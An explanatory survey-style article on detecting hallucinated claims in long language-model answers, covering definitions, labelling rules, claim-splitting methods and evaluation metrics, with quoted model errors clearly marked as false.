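# Claim-level hallucination detection in language model outputs: definition, labelling and evaluation on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

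## The task: finding the false claims in a long answer

Claim-level hallucination detection is the task of identifying the false statements in a language model's answer. People ask language models for biographies, medical explanations or accounts of court cases, and get several paragraphs in which most statements are true and a few are false. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations, though they disagree about exactly what the term covers. A claim is a statement in the answer that someone could judge true or false on its own. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely each claim is to be hallucinated.

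Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that many true statements can easily hide a few false ones, which read just as smoothly.

A long answer can contain a false claim among many true ones. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) print the text that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote for the prompt "Tell me a bio of Christopher Wren." Much of it is right. Wren was an architect, a mathematician and an astronomer, and he designed the new St Paul's Cathedral after the Great Fire of 1666. But the text also includes the sentence "In 1650, he was appointed a professor of astronomy at Gresham College". Wren did hold that chair, but McLachlan (2019), in *Men will stretch out their eyes*, dates the appointment to seven years later, on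 7 August 1657. In 1650 Wren was 17 and had just arrived in Oxford as a student.

### Why one score per answer is not enough

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compares two generated texts. The knowledge source supports two thirds of the facts in one and a tenth in the other, but a test that passes a text only if everything in it is right gives both zero. ChatGPT's biographies in the same study contained about 35 facts each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them, so few answers of that length could pass. Adding a middle label such as "partly supported" does not solve this problem, because annotators tend to disagree about what it covers.

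Judging each sentence as a whole is often still too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, as the Wren sentence does.

The percentage of supported facts is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show which facts are wrong. A reader who knows that 58% of ChatGPT's facts are supported still can't tell which dates in a biography to trust. The errors are also unevenly distributed. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the prompts became more obscure, and that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones.

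### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that". The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives 0.77 to "the". This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

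These numbers are the token probabilities. Each one measures how likely a token is to continue this particular text, and it reflects truth only to the extent that true continuations tend to be likely.

The Wren sentence shows how loose that connection can be. It opens with the date, so Mistral 7B produced "1650" before writing what happened that year. The previous sentence was about Wren's studies at Wadham College, Oxford, and he did arrive there in 1650, so "In 1650, he" could have begun a true sentence. The claim became false only a few words later, at "professor". A low probability on "1650" might therefore reflect only how many topics could have come next in the biography, and a high one would not be evidence for the professorship.

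Between the text and the probabilities lies a stack of layers, anywhere from a dozen to nearly a hundred or more. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer then computes a new vector for that token, taking in more of the surrounding text. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. The hidden state $h$ at the last layer produces the token probabilities:

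$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(hU)$$

Here $U$ is a fixed matrix that turns the vector into one number per token in the vocabulary, and softmax rescales those numbers to be positive and add up to 1. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of entries at each layer, so it gives a detector much more information than the probabilities alone.

The layers take in context through a mechanism called attention. In a chapter on the transformer, the standard design for language models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To build the new vector for "it", the layer draws most heavily on the vectors for "chicken" and "road", since "it" could refer to either. The shares are the attention weights. In simplified form, the new vector for token $i$ is

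$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. Each layer makes this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and each head has its own weights. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads in total. At the word "professor" in the Wren sentence, their weights record how much each head drew on "1650" and how much on other earlier tokens.

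Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read all these numbers. This is called white-box access, and in practice it requires an open-weight model, one whose maker has published its parameters, as Mistral did here. Users of a closed model may see only the text it returns, which is called black-box access. A black-box detector can still, for example, compare several answers to the same prompt, but it can't use hidden states or attention weights.

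### The steps, on one sentence

The first step is to define what makes a claim a hallucination and decide what to check it against. That decision is easy for the date of Wren's professorship, because historians agree on it, but harder for a summary of a document or a claim that no source mentions.

The next job is to split the sentence into atomic claims, each of which carries a single piece of information. A reasonable split gives three:

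1. Wren became a professor of astronomy.
2. The professorship was at Gresham College.
3. The appointment came in 1650.

The splitter replaced "he" with a name so that the claim makes sense on its own. It also has to record which words in the answer each claim came from, because Shelmanov and colleagues treat a claim as a subset of the answer's tokens. The word "appointed" is part of all three claims, but "1650" is part of only the last.

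Then somebody, or some other model, labels the claims. The professorship and the college are supported and the year is unsupported.

The detector computes a score between 0 and 1 for each claim without access to those labels. Shelmanov and colleagues write this score as $U(c \mid x, t)$, where $c$ is the claim, $x$ the prompt and $t$ the tokens of the answer. In their illustration, the false claim that Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards gets 0.91, and the claim about her Golden Globe gets 0.31. They show scores to readers by colouring phrases green below 0.2 and red from 0.6 upward, and leave the rest unmarked. On the Wren sentence, a good detector would score the year higher than the other two claims, and the usual metrics measure how reliably it does so over thousands of claims.

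The last step is to test the detector on other subjects, languages and models, because one that does well on biographies may have learned something that applies only to biographies.

An error at one step affects the steps after it. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole, the labeller has to mark all of it false, including the correct claim about the professorship. If the labeller wrongly accepts 1650, a detector that correctly flags the year is scored as making a mistake.

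### Where the evidence comes from

A detector can look for evidence in outside documents. A claim about Wren, for example, can be checked against a biography of him. This method works on any text, whether a person or a model wrote it. However, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and several calls to a language model. Sources also have gaps, as Fadeeva and colleagues point out, and a true claim about a minor figure may appear in none of them.

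Checking the model's own uncertainty takes much less work. If the sentence had put the year last, as in "he became professor of astronomy in", and the model had spread its probability over 1650, 1657 and 1661, whichever year came out would have been close to a guess, and the token probabilities would show it. Fadeeva and colleagues build their detector on this idea and score claims without consulting any outside source. This approach can miss a falsehood that the training texts repeat often enough, because the model will reproduce it with high probability.

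The remaining source is patterns learned from labelled claims. Researchers collect a model's answers, label the claims in them, and train a second, much smaller model to predict the labels from the first model's internal numbers. Shelmanov and colleagues use attention weights and token probabilities, while Obeso and colleagues use hidden states. An untrained white-box detector could use largely the same numbers, but a formula fixed in advance would determine which of them count. A trained detector learns this from examples of true and false claims. Training still draws on outside knowledge through the labels, which Obeso and colleagues get from a stronger model with web search, but the detector doesn't need that checking once it is trained. The confident-error problem remains, and Shelmanov and colleagues concede that their detector cannot help when a model's training has taught it misinformation.

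### Checking afterwards and flagging during writing

A developer who wants to know how often a model gets things wrong doesn't need the result immediately. Min and colleagues had people check biographies at about $4 each, then automated the check and ran it on 6,500 texts that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. They report an error rate below 2% for the automated estimate of the percentage of supported facts. That is good enough for comparing models, but wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in a percentage, so a reader checking a single date could still get a wrong verdict.

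Flagging false claims while the model writes requires warnings to appear with the text, which leaves no time for a round of web searches for each claim. Obeso and colleagues, who have long medical and legal answers in mind, score each token as it appears instead of whole claims, because a claim is often incomplete until its sentence ends. Their detector is designed to find invented names, dates and citations. They also show that a system can use the scores to stop and decline to answer when the risk gets high. The Wren sentence would still be difficult to score this way, because "1650" is its second word and the sentence has not yet shown what the date refers to.

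*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In one example, a model works out where Descartes was born. Its first 15 steps are sound. In the next seven it wavers between France and the Netherlands, and in the last eight it corrects the error, though some doubt remains. Someone who checked only the end would miss the faulty steps in the middle.

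Both uses grew out of research on automatic summaries, which tested whether a summary stuck to its source document. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people read the output of several summarisation systems and found substantial invented content from every one. Entailment models, which predict whether one text implies another, tracked these human judgements better than the standard metrics did. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an analysis of three systems in which 25% of summaries had hallucinated content, and notes that such a summary could still score well on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap. Drawing on the summarisation checks, Min and colleagues (2023) scored atomic facts against Wikipedia instead of a single source document. Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) published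 what they believed to be the first study of uncertainty scores for individual claims. In 2025, Shelmanov and colleagues trained detectors for claims, and Obeso and colleagues trained detectors for the names and dates inside them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

For a trained detector, a prompt is in-domain if it is the same kind as the prompts used to produce its training data, and out-of-domain otherwise. Shelmanov and colleagues trained their main detector on answers to 3,300 requests for biographies; Mistral 7B's answers contained about 68,000 claims. For this detector, "Tell me a bio of Christopher Wren" is in-domain and "Tell me about the invention of WiFi and its inventor" is out-of-domain. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) includes the WiFi prompt in a similar test on newer models, and Qwen3-8B's answer names a nonexistent inventor, Victor W. Grantham, described as a researcher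 at Hewlett-Packard.

Users rarely keep to the domain of the training prompts. Developers have to choose those prompts in advance, and they choose based on what is easy to label. Min and colleagues explain that they picked biographies because the facts are specific and not a matter of opinion, and because Wikipedia covers them reasonably well. Those are good reasons for a benchmark, but they have little to do with what people ask a chatbot, which may be about a drug interaction or a tenancy dispute. Even the WiFi prompt departs only slightly from biographies, since it still asks about a person and what they did.

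Researchers disagree about how much a detector's performance drops outside its training domain. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) cites experiments in which trained detectors perform much worse, and attributes the drop to features specific to the training subject. Shelmanov and colleagues report better results. On Mistral 7B's answers, their biography-trained detector beat every untrained method they tried on all seven other subjects, from cities to historical events, although they acknowledge that it works best on the kind of data it was trained on. Both accounts may be right, because they test on subjects that differ from the training data to different degrees. A typical setup in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* trains on mathematics and tests on conversational question answering, which are much less alike than biographies and city histories.

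## Deciding what counts as a hallucinated claim

Whether a claim counts as hallucinated depends on what it is checked against, and researchers have chosen different sources of truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A user gives a model a passage saying that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

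Liu and colleagues want every definition of hallucination to specify a reference world, meaning whatever determines what is true, and a rule for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim is true, false or unknown in that world, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. This does not settle which reference world to choose.

### The world, a document or the training data

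Researchers first defined hallucination by comparing a model's output with its source text. In early work on machine translation, a hallucination was a translation that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Maynez and colleagues applied a similar idea to summaries, counting wording that the source document didn't support as hallucinated even if it was true. Researchers now call agreement with a supplied document faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, and a summary can have either without the other.

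Research on summaries and similar tasks made two other terms standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither confirms nor refutes. These definitions fit poorly when a model writes a biography of Wren from memory, because the user has supplied no source.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark, keep both words but redefine them for language models. For them, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the user's input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. Their examples have some odd consequences:

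- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the Paris Games of 2024 this is wrong, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination.
- A document places the 2024 Games somewhere other than Paris. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model says Paris. This is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination.
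- A user asks about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong that doesn't exist, and the model describes its collection. This is an extrinsic hallucination.

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality for two main reasons. Factuality is judged against an outside authority, which people may not agree on, whereas hallucination is judged against the input and training data, which are fixed for a given model. The remedies also differ. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while access to up-to-date documents can make its answers more factual. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) credits a version of this separation to Augenstein and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed defining hallucination as a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

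Few people outside the company that made a model can search its training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models saw it in training. They leave out web search because it could turn up facts newer than the training data. They therefore check each claim against Wikipedia, which is close to how Min and colleagues measured what they called factuality.

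Training data can also contradict itself. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traces false claims back to training text, gives the example of a dataset that contains both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place his birth in Kenya. Bang and colleagues don't count a claim as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it. By that rule, a model trained on this dataset could say that Obama was born in Kenya without hallucinating.

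Other researchers count any false claim about the world as a hallucination, wherever the error came from. Obeso and colleagues define hallucinations as content that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of claims in four languages, also covers only factual errors. This definition suits readers better, because someone who copies 1650 into an essay about Wren is just as wrong whether the model learned the date from a bad web page or made it up. An outsider can also check whether a claim is false.

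Counting every false claim as a hallucination puts detectors that rely on the model's internal numbers at a disadvantage, since they lose points for missing falsehoods that the model learned in training. It still seems the better choice for a tool that warns readers. Judging claims against the training data is more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model made an error.

### When the evidence is missing

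Liu and colleagues say that evaluators should mark a claim as unknown, and not automatically treat it as a hallucination, when there is no evidence for or against it. In one of their examples, a retrieved document says that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. A model answers that the country's capital is Freedstadt and its population is two million. The claim about the capital is false, but the claim about the population is unknown because the document doesn't mention population.

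The argument against counting only contradicted claims is that sources rarely contradict pure inventions. Probably no web page says that Storyhouse doesn't exist, or that nobody called Victor W. Grantham invented WiFi. An invented claim would then not count as a hallucination if its subject were so obscure that nobody had written about it.

Existing schemes handle this in different ways. Besides the three papers already mentioned, the table includes *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that extracts claims and writes a search query for each.

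| Scheme | Labels | A specific claim with no evidence either way |
|---|---|---|
| Shelmanov and colleagues | supported, unsupported, unknown | has no label of its own |
| Obeso and colleagues | supported, not supported, insufficient information | counts as hallucinated |
| Xu and colleagues | correct, hallucinated, unverifiable | counts as not hallucinated in the main results |
| Dentan and colleagues | correct, incorrect | counts as incorrect |

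Shelmanov and colleagues intend their "unknown" label for general claims whose truth it would be meaningless to estimate, although the name seems to suggest missing evidence. GPT-4o assigns the labels, and the definitions don't make clear which one it should give a specific but obscure claim.

The rule used by Obeso and colleagues suits their search for invented names and citations, because a court case or journal article that a web search can't find may well not exist. The rule works less well for claims about little-known people, since sources on them have gaps.

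Xu and colleagues check each claim against ten search results. They count unverifiable cases and cases where their system failed as free of hallucination, so a weak search makes answers look more accurate than they are. They also report separate results for the verifiable cases.

Dentan and colleagues at first included a third, neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant information. Their labelling models rarely used it, yet it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so they dropped it and labelled everything again. They now count an unverifiable claim as incorrect. But they also discard any answer on which their two labelling models disagree about even one claim, which leaves 20,751 of the original 34,145 claims. The benchmark therefore excludes many doubtful claims, and results on it describe the clearer cases. Each question also comes with a Wikipedia page that contains the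 answer, so a failure to find support there is stronger evidence that a claim is incorrect than it would be for an open-ended prompt.

These rules can greatly change a reported rate. Suppose the evidence supports 14 of an answer's 20 claims and contradicts 3, and the labeller finds no evidence about the other 3.

- If only contradicted claims count as hallucinated, the rate is 3/20, or 15%.
- If claims without evidence count too, it is 6/20, or 30%.
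- If the labeller leaves out the claims without evidence, it is 3/17, or 17.6%.

Whether missing evidence counts as hallucination also changes the detector's measured results. Suppose the detector flags exactly the six claims that lack support. All six warnings are correct if missing evidence counts, but three are false alarms if it doesn't. Counting it also affects training, because a trained detector then learns partly to recognise claims that are hard to look up.

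### Opinions, approximations and hedges

"Wren was England's greatest architect" is an opinion that evidence can't settle. Xu and colleagues instruct their claim extractor to leave out subjective and ambiguous statements, so these are never labelled. Dentan and colleagues label every piece of the answer. They tell annotators to mark a piece correct only if it is clearly true and relevant to the question, so an opinion would presumably be marked incorrect.

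The labelling instructions are unusually specific about numbers. Dates, rankings and quantities below 100 have to match exactly. A population or an area can be off by up to 10% if the answer uses a word like "around". Without such a word, an inexact figure is incorrect.

They also count details that follow from a mistake as incorrect. If an answer names the wrong person and then gives that person's date of birth, both are incorrect, even if the date is right for the person named. Liu and colleagues judge such claims separately. In their example, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation and surrealism. They mark the first claim as false, because Jon Fosse won the prize, but mark the claim about Murakami's themes as true. In a long answer with one wrong name, the choice between these rules could change the number of hallucinated claims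 from one to ten.

Hedged errors are harder to classify. Suppose the model had written that Wren was "probably" appointed in 1650. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define hallucinations as confident errors and regard a hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They would not call this claim a hallucination if the hedge reflected the model's actual uncertainty about that particular answer. This condition matters because a model that hedges everything gives the reader no information. Even a model whose hedges matched its uncertainty would make some confident errors. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them.

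Many researchers agree that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty but don't make the distinction in their own work. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 said the distinction should be made, and 4 said their own work had made it. They also examined papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

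Whether openly uncertain answers count as hallucinations affects what a good detection score means. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. If a test counts both as hallucinations, a detector therefore earns credit for flagging phrases such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", which readers can see for themselves.

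The claim splitter has to preserve hedges to keep hedged claims separate from unhedged ones. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true". They would exclude a vague "likely" from their definition, but "X is 70% likely" is a testable claim.

### Refusals, and rates that count questions

Dentan and colleagues label a refusal as correct. This is reasonable for a detector, because a statement that the model found no information is true and the reader needs no warning about it.

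Dividing errors by attempted answers, as Bang and colleagues do, can be misleading when comparing models. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, they found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, refused 83% of the time and got 48% of its attempted answers wrong. GPT-4o refused 4% of the time and got 45% of its attempted answers wrong. The two models look similar by this measure, but if refusals counted as correct answers, their error rates would be about 8% and 43%.

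The "hallucination rate" in Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, uses yet another denominator. This benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers, and the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of questions the model declined. Fully correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

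In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly, which tied for the highest accuracy. Its hallucination rate was 81%, but that rate covers only the 61% of questions it didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all questions.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose a well-informed model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, while a cautious one gets 10 right and 18 wrong and declines the other 72. Jackson and colleagues' formula gives the well-informed model a rate of 100% and the cautious one 20%. Dividing errors by attempted answers gives 10% and 64%, respectively.

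Neither figure measures what share of the claims in a biography are false. A biography contains dozens of claims that nobody asked about individually, so we cannot count the questions the model failed to answer.

### Errors made despite knowing the answer

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors differ from errors caused by missing knowledge. It classifies errors by whether the model has the correct answer stored in its parameters and by how certain the model is of the wrong one.

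To test what three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew, they collected six answers to each question from each model. The model produced one by always picking the most probable token, and the other five were sampled randomly. They concluded that the model knew the answer if all six matched the reference answer, and that it didn't if none matched. They set aside the questions that fell in between, which made up less than 6% of the total.

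They then asked the models the known questions again with different wording around them. Some versions asked for accuracy, some set up a character, and some contained typos. The models got between 3% and 14% of these questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

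Simhi and colleagues tested their division with steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal numbers to push them towards the pattern seen in correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. On one of their two question sets, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the others. This supports the division, though most errors of both types remained.

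Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction with a much looser test. If any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. With 30 paraphrases per question, a Gemma model answered the median semantic illusion correctly on only 17% of them, and a Llama model on 13%. This is far below the six correct answers out of six that Simhi and colleagues required as evidence of knowledge, and some of the successes could be lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues also point out that trying more rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the classification depends on how many they try.

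The distinction helps to find a detector's weak points, but it doesn't change what a reader needs to know, since a false date is false either way. Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on certainty did well overall but poorly on confident errors about known facts. In Kim and colleagues' tests, confabulations were hard to detect, and the model's internal signals were more informative than its output.

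Adding this distinction to a set of long answers would take a lot of work. Both tests start from a question with a known answer, so someone would have to write such a question for each false claim and ask the model it several times. The results would hold only for that model, because Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between the known questions that different models got wrong.

### What to write down

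A written definition should allow someone else to label the same answers in the same way. For a detector that checks biographies, it has to record:

- The evidence, with its version and date. Liu and colleagues suggest a fixed source such as a Wikipedia snapshot.
- Which source wins in a conflict, for example a scholarly life of Wren over an encyclopedia entry.
- What the model could see when it wrote the answer, including any document in the prompt.
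- Whether a claim without evidence counts as hallucinated, counts as correct or leaves the calculation.
- Which statements get no label, such as opinions, and how refusals count.
- How exact a number has to be, and what happens to true details about the wrong person.
- Whether a hedged error gets the same label as a confident one.
- What the reported rate divides by: all claims, only those with evidence, or questions.

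## Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence's error rate depends on how it is split into claims. The Wren sentence, "In 1650, he was appointed a professor of astronomy at Gresham College", contains one error. Counted as a single claim, it has an error rate of 100%. Splitting it into the professorship, the college and the year gives three claims, one of them false, so the rate falls to 33%. A program that splits at every small word, such as "a" or "of", produces five pieces, one of which contains the error, and the rate falls to 20%.

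How an answer is split also affects how well a detector works. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that sample several answers to one prompt and look for disagreement. Scoring claims generally gave better results than scoring whole sentences.

### Atomic facts

Min and colleagues call atomic claims "atomic facts". In their human study, an older OpenAI model called InstructGPT drafted the list of facts for each biography, and annotators revised it. A second group of annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score for an answer $y$ is the share of its facts that the knowledge source supports:

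$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts, $C$ is the knowledge source, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. The Wren sentence scores 2/3 because the source supports two of its three facts.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates the formula's three assumptions: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Weighting every fact equally gives the splitter a lot of influence over the score. Wren's design of St Paul's counts no more than the fact that he was English, so padding a list with easy facts raises its score. The formula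 also doesn't measure how much the answer covers. A model that writes three safe facts about Wren and stops gets 100%, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward short answers.

Facts that a splitter might have discarded can also lower a model's score. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, which for ChatGPT mostly happened when the fact depended on an earlier, unsupported one. The published breakdown for ChatGPT is 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Its score of 58% is 50.0 divided by the sum of these three percentages. Without the irrelevant facts, it would be about 65%.

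It is also unclear when to stop splitting. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It obviously contains two claims, one for each state, but a splitter could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". Doing the same to the Wren sentence would add two true claims, "Gresham College exists" and "Wren held an appointment", and lower the error rate from one in three to one in five.

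### Verifiable claims, with their context

This method suits biographies, but many other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from SAFE, a system that checks claims with Google searches. From a simple explanation of why beetroot is red, SAFE's splitter extracted the claim that the pigment is like a superhero cape. No search result will support that claim, so the model loses credit for using a figure of speech.

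FActScore's splitter also leaves pronouns unresolved. From a biography of Lanny Flaherty it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", and a checker who sees only this claim can't tell whose credits they are. SAFE adds one step to repair such references and another to discard irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues estimate that these two steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text of the claims themselves.

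VeriScore repairs claims as it splits the answer. Its extraction model processes one sentence at a time and receives up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence as context, plus the question in question-answering tasks. It extracts only claims about a single event or state, including the times, places and other details that identify it, and skips advice, opinions, fiction and personal experience. The number of claims varies sensibly with the type of text. VeriScore extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from GPT-4's short stories, 2.08 from its biographies and 2.31 from its continuations of non-fiction books.

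Three people then compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements, so VeriScore won 93% of the time. That margin probably flatters VeriScore somewhat. The annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is exactly what VeriScore's instructions aim for. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which might have removed some of the offending claims. (They found that it removes good claims as well.)

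The annotators also objected to overlapping claims. From one passage about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The model gets credit four times for roughly one statement if the passage is right, and loses credit three times if the house isn't a museum.

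VeriScore avoids this by splitting sentences less finely. In an earlier version of the paper, Song and colleagues treat the statement that Jensen Huang founded Nvidia in California in 1993 as one claim with three parts, which fails if any part fails. By this rule, the Wren sentence stays whole and is unsupported. VeriScore can therefore handle statements that don't split well. Their examples include the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting that claim would lose the point about precedent.

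The VeriScore metric also corrects for short answers. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in an answer and $|C|$ the number of extracted claims, precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right)$$

and the answer's score is $2PR/(P+R)$, or 0 if the evidence supports nothing. $K$ is the median number of claims that all the tested models produced for that kind of prompt. Suppose $K$ is 20 and a cautious model writes ten claims, nine of them supported. Its precision is 0.9, but its recall is only 0.45, and it scores 0.6. The comparison is fair only if every answer goes through the same splitter, since a finer cut would raise $S$ for one model while $K$ stayed put.

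### Ambiguity and missing context

Some sentences have no single correct split because they have more than one meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. A splitter that picks one meaning may produce a false claim that the answer never made.

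Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, uses a language model in three stages. First, it removes content that nobody could verify. Second, it checks each ambiguous sentence to see whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on one meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit; otherwise, it drops the entire sentence, including any clear parts. Third, it splits what remains into claims and puts words inferred from the context in square brackets, so that readers can see which words were not in the answer. Molecular Facts, a 2024 method by Gunjal and Durrett, adds missing context to claims. Metropolitansky and Larson object that it forces the model to choose a meaning and lets it draw on its own memory to do so, which can introduce new errors.

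It is hard to judge how much context a claim needs just by reading it. In another of their examples, a speaker called John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric cars. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete on its own, but a checker might find that Smith opposes regulating healthcare and mark the claim false. Conversely, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete, but only one court fits that description.

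They therefore test whether adding context changes the verdict. For each claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible and search for evidence on both. With Google as the search engine, adding context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the splitter. In another 8% to 10%, each version's own search results supported it, but the results for the short version did not support the full one. For example, if the original sentence described Stephen Miller as an architect of immigration policy, results about a Miller who designs buildings could support the short claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" but not the full one.

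The three-way split of the Wren sentence has the same problem. "The appointment came in 1650" doesn't identify the appointment, so a search could return someone else's. "Wren's appointment as professor of astronomy at Gresham College came in 1650" does identify it, but repeats the other two claims. If Mistral 7B had also got the college wrong, the claim about the year would be false for two reasons. Adding context therefore makes a claim less atomic, and splitting requires a compromise between the two.

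Metropolitansky and Larson used the same GPT-4o model to run four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The fourth, DnD, splits a sentence and adds context in a single prompt. For the two columns on coverage, they used another GPT-4o prompt to break each sentence into pieces of information and mark which were verifiable.

| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable pieces covered | Unverifiable pieces left out |
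|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, but about one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, so a checker could attribute the splitter's errors to the model. VeriScore's claims did not have this problem, but it missed 44% of the verifiable information. This seems inconsistent with the 93% preference in the earlier study. Perhaps people comparing two lists notice a silly claim more readily than a missing one, though the two studies also used different texts.

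Claimify has the best balance here, but its designers chose the tests and ran them on a single dataset. It led the context test by only about two percentage points. The designers leave atomicity out of their criteria because, in three earlier studies they cite, finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking.

### Marking the original text

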